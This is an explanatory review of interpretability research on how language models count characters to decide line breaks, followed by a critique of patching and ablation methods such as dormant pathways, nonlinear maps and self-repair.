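An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one table of weights to get a "query", and each earlier token's activation by another to get a "key". The dot product of the query and key determines how much attention the earlier token receives. In this task, the current token's activation encodes the character count so far, and the newline token's activation encodes the width of the line it ended.

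Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate one curve against the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If the curves were plain circles, the score for count i and width k would be

cos(w(k − i − ε)),

where w is the angle between neighbouring counts and ε is the head's offset. The score peaks when ε characters remain, whatever the width. Numbers stored on straight lines would not allow this. The product of 42 and 50 is 2,100, but the product of 42 and 150 is 6,300, although 108 characters remain in the second case.

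In the archival version of the study (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), the residual-stream directions for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25 and match best when the two numbers are equal. After the boundary head's weights act on them, the best cosine is close to 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such structure, so not just any head would produce this alignment.

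A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space, because its output is similar when 5 or 17 characters remain. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that they would find others with different offsets. The outputs of three such heads add up to a curve in two dimensions, on which the possible amounts of remaining space are evenly spaced.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

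Near the end of the model, the remaining space and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular subspaces. Adding the two representations therefore preserves both numbers, and a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. If the coordinates were the two numbers themselves, the boundary would be the line where they are equal. With 8 characters remaining, "aluminum" would fall on one side because it needs 9, including the space, and "tin" would fall on the other because it needs 4.

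Gurnee and colleagues built such a boundary from average activations and applied it to real text. In 91% of random pairs, it scored a place where the line should break higher than a place where it should not. This shows that the information is present in a convenient form, but not that the model's last layers use this boundary. They think there must be more to this step, since many words consist of several tokens. They also leave open how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width.

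### What the interventions support

The researchers tested the count by setting its subspace to zero in one early layer. Their baseline was a random subspace of the same size. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline, so the count subspace is needed specifically for line breaks. But the result would be the same whatever shape the counts formed inside that subspace.

They then changed the count in the aluminum example. To make the model treat the 42-character line as if it had c characters, they replaced the activation a with

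a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activation for count c. They did this in three early layers for the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent with each other. The newline prediction changed with the count, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the curve. The same two tests worked on the two-dimensional subspace for the remaining space.

These swaps show that both the count and the remaining space affect the model's newline prediction. Like the earlier interventions on the month circle, they don't show how the model gets from the count to the remaining space. The case for line breaking is stronger because the researchers also identified the heads that connect the two quantities, and they could read the rotation from the heads' weights.

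Another test changed the text instead of the activations. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", which in listings of code changes marks a place where a line's length might sensibly be counted from. The researchers created what they call a "visual illusion" by inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line length. The insertion drew the heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 before.

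They tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the newline as the top prediction. A few, mainly from code, such as ">>" and "}}", disrupted the newline prediction much more. The size of the disruption correlated with how much the pair diverted the counting heads' attention.

The illusion supports the claim that these heads measure a line from its opening newline. A second result makes it less plausible that code symbols make a newline less likely for some unrelated reason. When the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, "@@" also misled it, and the answer depended on how much text came after the "@@", as expected if the measurement restarts there. A more direct test would be to block only the heads' attention to "@@" and check whether the newline returns.

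### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models with public weights, using text wrapped at 150 characters. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7% of newlines correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech attributes this gap mainly to differences in training text.

Probe accuracy on the character count was a poor indicator of how well a model predicted newlines. Pythia-160m had a slightly higher probe R² than Pythia-410m (0.74 against 0.72) but predicted only 36.1% of newlines.

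In the three stronger models for which T-Tech fitted a rotation, the curve made one full turn in about 155 characters. T-Tech notes that this matches the wrapping width. But the width was also the range of counts in the analysis, so the period might reflect where the data ended. Wrapping the text at 100 characters and repeating the fit would help settle this.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the period is not a fixed property of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, an ideal helix fitted the activations well for counts from 20 to 150, with an R² of 0.69. Extending the range to 300 reduced R² to 0.18, because the curve did not make a second turn in the same three dimensions.

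They also ran ablations. Removing the three leading principal components of the count averages raised the error on 150-character lines from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. But removing the three directions that probes had identified as the helix hardly changed the error within the fitted range. The model evidently depends on the count, but a helix that fits well can lie in directions the model doesn't need.

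Todd and colleagues then trained small additions to the model's early layers to bring the activations closer to an ideal shape, without rewarding correct newlines.

| Training target | Average error, in characters |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.5 |
| Correct next tokens | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix in the probe directions | 7.3 |
| The count as a single number | 7.9 |
| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
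| Ideal helix in the three leading components | 13.2 |

They regard the improvement from the helix as support for the earlier account of the mechanism. It is good evidence that a more accurate count leads to better line breaks, but the helix did only slightly better than a single number. Copying the improved helix from the trained model into the original one reduced the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, so most of the benefit came from other changes during training.

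### Other tasks and other architectures

The comparison step has a parallel in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked that model for sentences of a given length that ended in a given word. Three heads in layer 18 respond at different, overlapping stages as the end of the sentence approaches, much like Haiku's boundary heads.

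The model also uses these heads when it has to infer the length. The researchers gave it two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and replaced the activations at their closing marks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually ended a third string near the shorter length. This shows that the closing marks carry the target length, as newlines carry the line width in Haiku.

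In the heads' queries and keys, position and target length form two aligned curves with the same ringing. The match with Haiku is based on comparing these curves, since Dunefsky and colleagues did not intervene on the alignment itself. Probes built from the heads' output also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, so the mechanism may be used for many tasks.

The pattern doesn't extend to every ordered quantity. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component captured more than 90% of the variation among the averages. Indentation needed two or three components, and the size of numbers needed four or five, with no clear order.

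The bracket result is weaker evidence of a curve than it appears. In the smaller Gemma model, tokens outside any bracket are separated from the rest and depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, so one component could dominate even if there is little curve.

Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each head's query weights rearrange the distances between values. On a scale where 0 means no rearrangement, the highest score for indentation was 0.80 in Qwen but 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's heads rearranged number sizes almost as strongly (0.72), but they kept the values in order only for indentation. A high score alone therefore does not indicate the mechanism found in Haiku, which also requires the queries to line up with suitable keys.

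Bassi and Tomar write in their workshop abstract that patching "causally confirms" that these subspaces carry relevant information. The patching reduced a probe's accuracy, but they acknowledge in the full paper that it did not test whether the model's output depends on the subspaces.

### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found the mechanism through discrete features, which they extracted with a method related to sparse autoencoders. Ten features respond to the character count, each within its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. They rebuilt the curve of 150 averages closely from the ten features alone, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

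They treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of one object, and for the boundary heads this is easy to check. Suppose two features with directions d₁ and d₂ are active in amounts a₁ and a₂, so that the activation is x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. If Q and K are the head's query and key weights and y is the activation at the newline, the head's score is

(Qx)·(Ky) = a₁(Qd₁)·(Ky) + a₂(Qd₂)·(Ky).

The left side describes the head as rotating a point on a curve, while the right side describes two features that each contribute to the head's score. Because the two sides are always equal, no intervention on this step could favour one description over the other. They could differ as accounts of the mechanism only at a nonlinear step, for example if a later layer responded to a mixture of counts 20 and 100 as two separate counts rather than one uncertain count.

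The descriptions do leave out different things. Three of the features that Gurnee and colleagues found cover the same range of about 20 to 45 characters, but one responds at all line widths, one responds more strongly on wide lines, and one responds more strongly near the boundary. A single curve of averages omits these differences. But the curve makes the rotation much easier to see, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of following many separate features a "complexity tax".

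It is also unclear how much a list of features reflects the model rather than the method that found them. Gurnee and colleagues obtained very similar ranges from dictionaries (sets of learned features) of different sizes, and consider the division natural. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that a dictionary can represent a curve either with a few features that together span its subspace or with many that each cover a short stretch. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dictionaries they trained combined the two and used far more features than the curves had dimensions. They suggest that this is why different training runs can produce different features for the same geometry. It may also explain why steering with a single feature is often unreliable, since turning up one feature can push the activation off the curve.

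## When the intervention itself misleads: patching and ablation put to the test

A patch can change the output as predicted and still mislead, if it does so by a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports such cases with distributed alignment search, the method Feucht and colleagues later used to locate month addition in Llama.

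### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first unit holds the input but has no connection to the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is zero for every input. The third carries the signal.

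Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 5 and patches parts of the hidden activation into a run on 1.

| Part patched in | Hidden activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixture is the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two original activations differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a component of 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The difference between the runs comes from the disconnected unit, but it affects the output through the dormant unit. The mixture is as good an explanation as the third unit if we judge only by the output.

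Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Wang and others had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but contributes little.

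That MLP has 3,072 units and writes into 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect anything later. The researchers trained a direction to encode the order of the names, removed the part of it that lay in those ineffective dimensions, and patched again. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score of 0% means no change, and a score above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

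| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later part of the model, so there they removed whatever the three main name-copying heads do not read. Removing the disconnected part barely weakened the effect of the residual-stream direction but eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a successful patch in that layer reveals little about what the MLP has learned.

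They also found such directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, including one that can make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which carries all communication between layers, and checking which other parts of the model write to a direction and read from it.

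### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the third unit, the obviously correct answer in the small network, fails the same test. The output depends only on the direction (0, 2, 1), and the component of the third unit's direction along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that component gives 1.8 instead of 5.

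However, that vector has a length of only 0.45, and Makelov's code scales it back to 1 before patching. Wu and colleagues write that scaling would make the failure worse, but with scaling the result is exactly 5. The mixture also gives 5 after scaling, so the test can't tell the right direction from the wrong one in this tiny network. The test can tell them apart in GPT-2, whose MLP writes into many dimensions.

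Holding the second unit at zero during the patch does separate the two, because the mixture then gives 1 while the third unit still gives 5. But in using this test, we assume that the units are the network's real parts. Makelov and colleagues concede that if we rotate the axes of the hidden layer, the mixture can take the role of the faithful direction. They reply that in real models, attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, so there is less reason to mix them.

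The two groups also disagree about how to score a patch. The MLP direction flipped GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the percentages in the table can be large even when behaviour doesn't change. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, the score is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues answer that several parts of a model often share a signal, so one that consistently supplies half the shift is important even if it can't flip the answer alone.

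Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiment on facts, which trained each direction on a single pair. Such a direction may only return the donor's answer. The experiment on names avoids this problem because it tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names, accuracy was about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups therefore agree on where GPT-2 represents the order of the names, but they disagree about what to call the weak effect in the MLP.

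### When a part does more than the whole

In both columns of the GPT-2 table, the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction in the MLP contributes 46.7% and the whole activation contributes −8%, the rest must contribute roughly −55%.

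The usual training objective favours such directions because it keeps rewarding a higher probability for the donor's answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the learned direction for film reviews moved the answer three times as far as changing the input did. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

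A large effect from patching along a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction isolates a concept especially well. It does not reliably indicate a dormant pathway either, since patching along Makelov's faithful direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so it provides a reference for what the network itself does at that point.

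### A map flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks only for directions and linear subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens without that restriction. In the general method, a reversible map turns an activation into a new list of numbers. The experimenter swaps some of these numbers between two runs, and the inverse map turns the result back into an activation. In distributed alignment search, the map is essentially a rotation.

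Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof's other main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible output has some activation that produces it.

Roughly, the map can identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's intermediate value for that input, and store it among the numbers to swap. After the swap, the inverse map can compute the algorithm's answer and return an activation that makes the network produce it. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, regardless of how the network computes its answers. With such a map, month questions that Llama answers correctly would fit both rotation around a circle and ordinary addition.

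The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but the experiments also covered networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues gave the task with two names to Pythia language models of four sizes, of which only the two largest learn it. A nonlinear map still reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes, whose weights were random. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's.

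The choice of map can also change the conclusion about where in a network a computation happens. A small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With a linear map, two of the candidate algorithms fitted the early layers much better than the third layer, but with a nonlinear map they fitted every layer almost perfectly.

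A linear map assumes that the network stores each of the algorithm's variables in its own flat subspace, so that an experimenter can swap one without changing the others. This is plausible for a circle of months, which lies in a plane. But a linear search may miss a variable that the network stores in some other way, and a more flexible map makes success less informative. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks, which is the dilemma in their title.

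Their results suggest a practical check, which is to test a map on names that were absent from training. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were new. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn one that generalizes to new cases.

### Thousands of circuits for one behaviour

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines a network small enough to try every possible circuit. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute this by checking for "A or B, but not both", or by checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

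The researchers deleted every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers. On average, they could interpret the units of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways, all consistent with the activations. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms and looking for units that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 matches that passed every patching test, with at least one for each algorithm.

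In a larger experiment, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

These counts partly reflect a lenient criterion, because a circuit qualifies if it works by itself, even if the intact network relies on something else. The researchers suggest also requiring evidence that the parts an explanation leaves out make no difference. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an explanation. Any of the explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but they can't all be right about its mechanism.

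### Activations the network never visits

Every ordinary input to the three-unit network produces an activation on the line (x, 0, x). The misleading patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is off that line, but patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is also off it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patches often create activations that ordinary inputs don't produce.

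Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs of activations, this kind of patching produces points outside almost any region other than a box lined up with the coordinates. In the daylight network, patching December's x into July gave (−1, 0.50), which is outside the circle.

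They also measured three common methods on real models: patching along an average difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a variant of distributed alignment search. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some experiments make much larger changes, multiplying a feature by up to 15. Feucht and colleagues enlarged Llama's number circles tenfold.

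A patch that moves an activation outside its natural region is not always harmful. If the next layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, and the patch adds an error v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the error disappears. If later layers use only the sign of a number, it doesn't matter whether a patch makes it 2 or 20. But an unnatural activation may switch on a pathway that ordinary inputs leave idle, or change behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Even an error that never reaches the output can distort an intermediate layer, so whether it matters depends on the claim being tested.

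As a remedy, Grant and colleagues train the map with an added penalty that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering patch accuracy. A second version, applied only to the directions under study, made interventions more reliable on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. They present both versions as a first step.

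Staying close to natural activations also limits what a patch can show. In the three-unit network, the only direction that changes the output and keeps the activation on the line is the line itself. Patching along it copies the first and third units together, so the result can't show which of them carries the signal. An experimenter can separate two things that always vary together only by creating a state that the network never reaches by itself.

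### Ablations that show too little

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) report in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer in language models, another layer changed its behaviour and partly made up for the loss. Similarly, a mutant without a particular gene can look normal because a similar gene does the same work. In zebrafish, interfering with an adhesion protein in one cell lineage caused no visible defect until researchers also interfered with it in another.

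This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers reduce the score of the leading token. If an ablation lowers that score, these layers may reduce it by less, which would hide some of the ablation's effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models in several families and found that the rest of the model compensated. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied a great deal between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. One cause is the final normalisation step, which divides the activation by its overall size.

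Suppose the final activation extends 6 units towards the right answer and 8 units in other directions. Its length is 10, so normalisation reduces the component towards the answer to 0.6. If we remove a head that supplied 3 of the 6 units, the length falls to 8.54 and the normalised component is 0.35. Dividing by the old length would have given 0.30. The drop is therefore about a sixth smaller than expected, although no other head or MLP has compensated for the removed head.

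*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "overdetermination" for cases where several pathways are each sufficient, and recommends more targeted interventions for them. One such intervention is to ablate a head while holding all later parts at their ordinary values. Suppose the head adds 3 points to the answer's score, and a later head compensates for its loss by adding 2. An ordinary ablation lowers the score by 1, but this one lowers it by 3. The drop of 1 measures how much the model depends on the head, while the drop of 3 measures what the head normally contributes. Holding the later parts fixed also forces the network into a combination of activations that it would not normally produce.

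### Ablations that seem to show too much

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system whose mechanism engineers already knew completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and treated three games as its behaviours: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They removed each of the simulated chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started.

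Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed individually. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that only one of the games happened to need during the test. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might have concluded that it contained transistors for *Donkey Kong*.

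The ablations correctly identified which transistors each game depended on, but inferring a part's function from the behaviour that fails without it would be a mistake. The work on stripe 2 in the fly avoided this by deleting particular binding sites to test predictions about which border of the stripe would move. An equivalent experiment on the chip would change the inputs to a suspected adder and check whether its output changed by the right amount.

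### Choosing an experiment that can separate the rivals

Joshi and colleagues recommend specifying the quantity to measure, the interventions allowed, and the hypotheses that those interventions could not tell apart. Suppose ablating a component makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. This shows that the ablation affects refusals on the prompts tested, but not that the component is the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

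The choice of inputs can make two hypotheses impossible to tell apart. If every cheerful text in an experiment is about holidays and every gloomy one is about illness, a direction for mood and a direction for topic will give the same results. The researcher needs cheerful texts about illness or gloomy ones about holidays. Researchers are more likely to notice this if they write down both hypotheses before the experiment.

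Todd and colleagues ran a discriminating test on month arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, using intervals of up to 95 months. The model initially answered 36.3% of the questions correctly. They then trained it to make its number circles more regular, as they had done with the helix of character counts, and accuracy rose to 73.3%. Training on the answers themselves gave 71.9%.

Copying the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3%, a negligible gain that copying random directions matched. If irregular circles had caused the mistakes, copying the improved ones should have corrected them. Copying the 16 directions that differed most between the two models recovered most of the improvement, so the benefit came mainly from other changes, as with line breaks.

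Testing on new inputs is another safeguard, but the inputs have to differ in the right way. New names exposed the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on the names task, but new sentences did not. Makelov's misleading direction in GPT-2 worked even with new names and new sentence templates, because the layer contains a disconnected part and a dormant part whatever the names are. A patch without the disconnected part showed that the direction was misleading, because the two explanations predicted different results for that patch.
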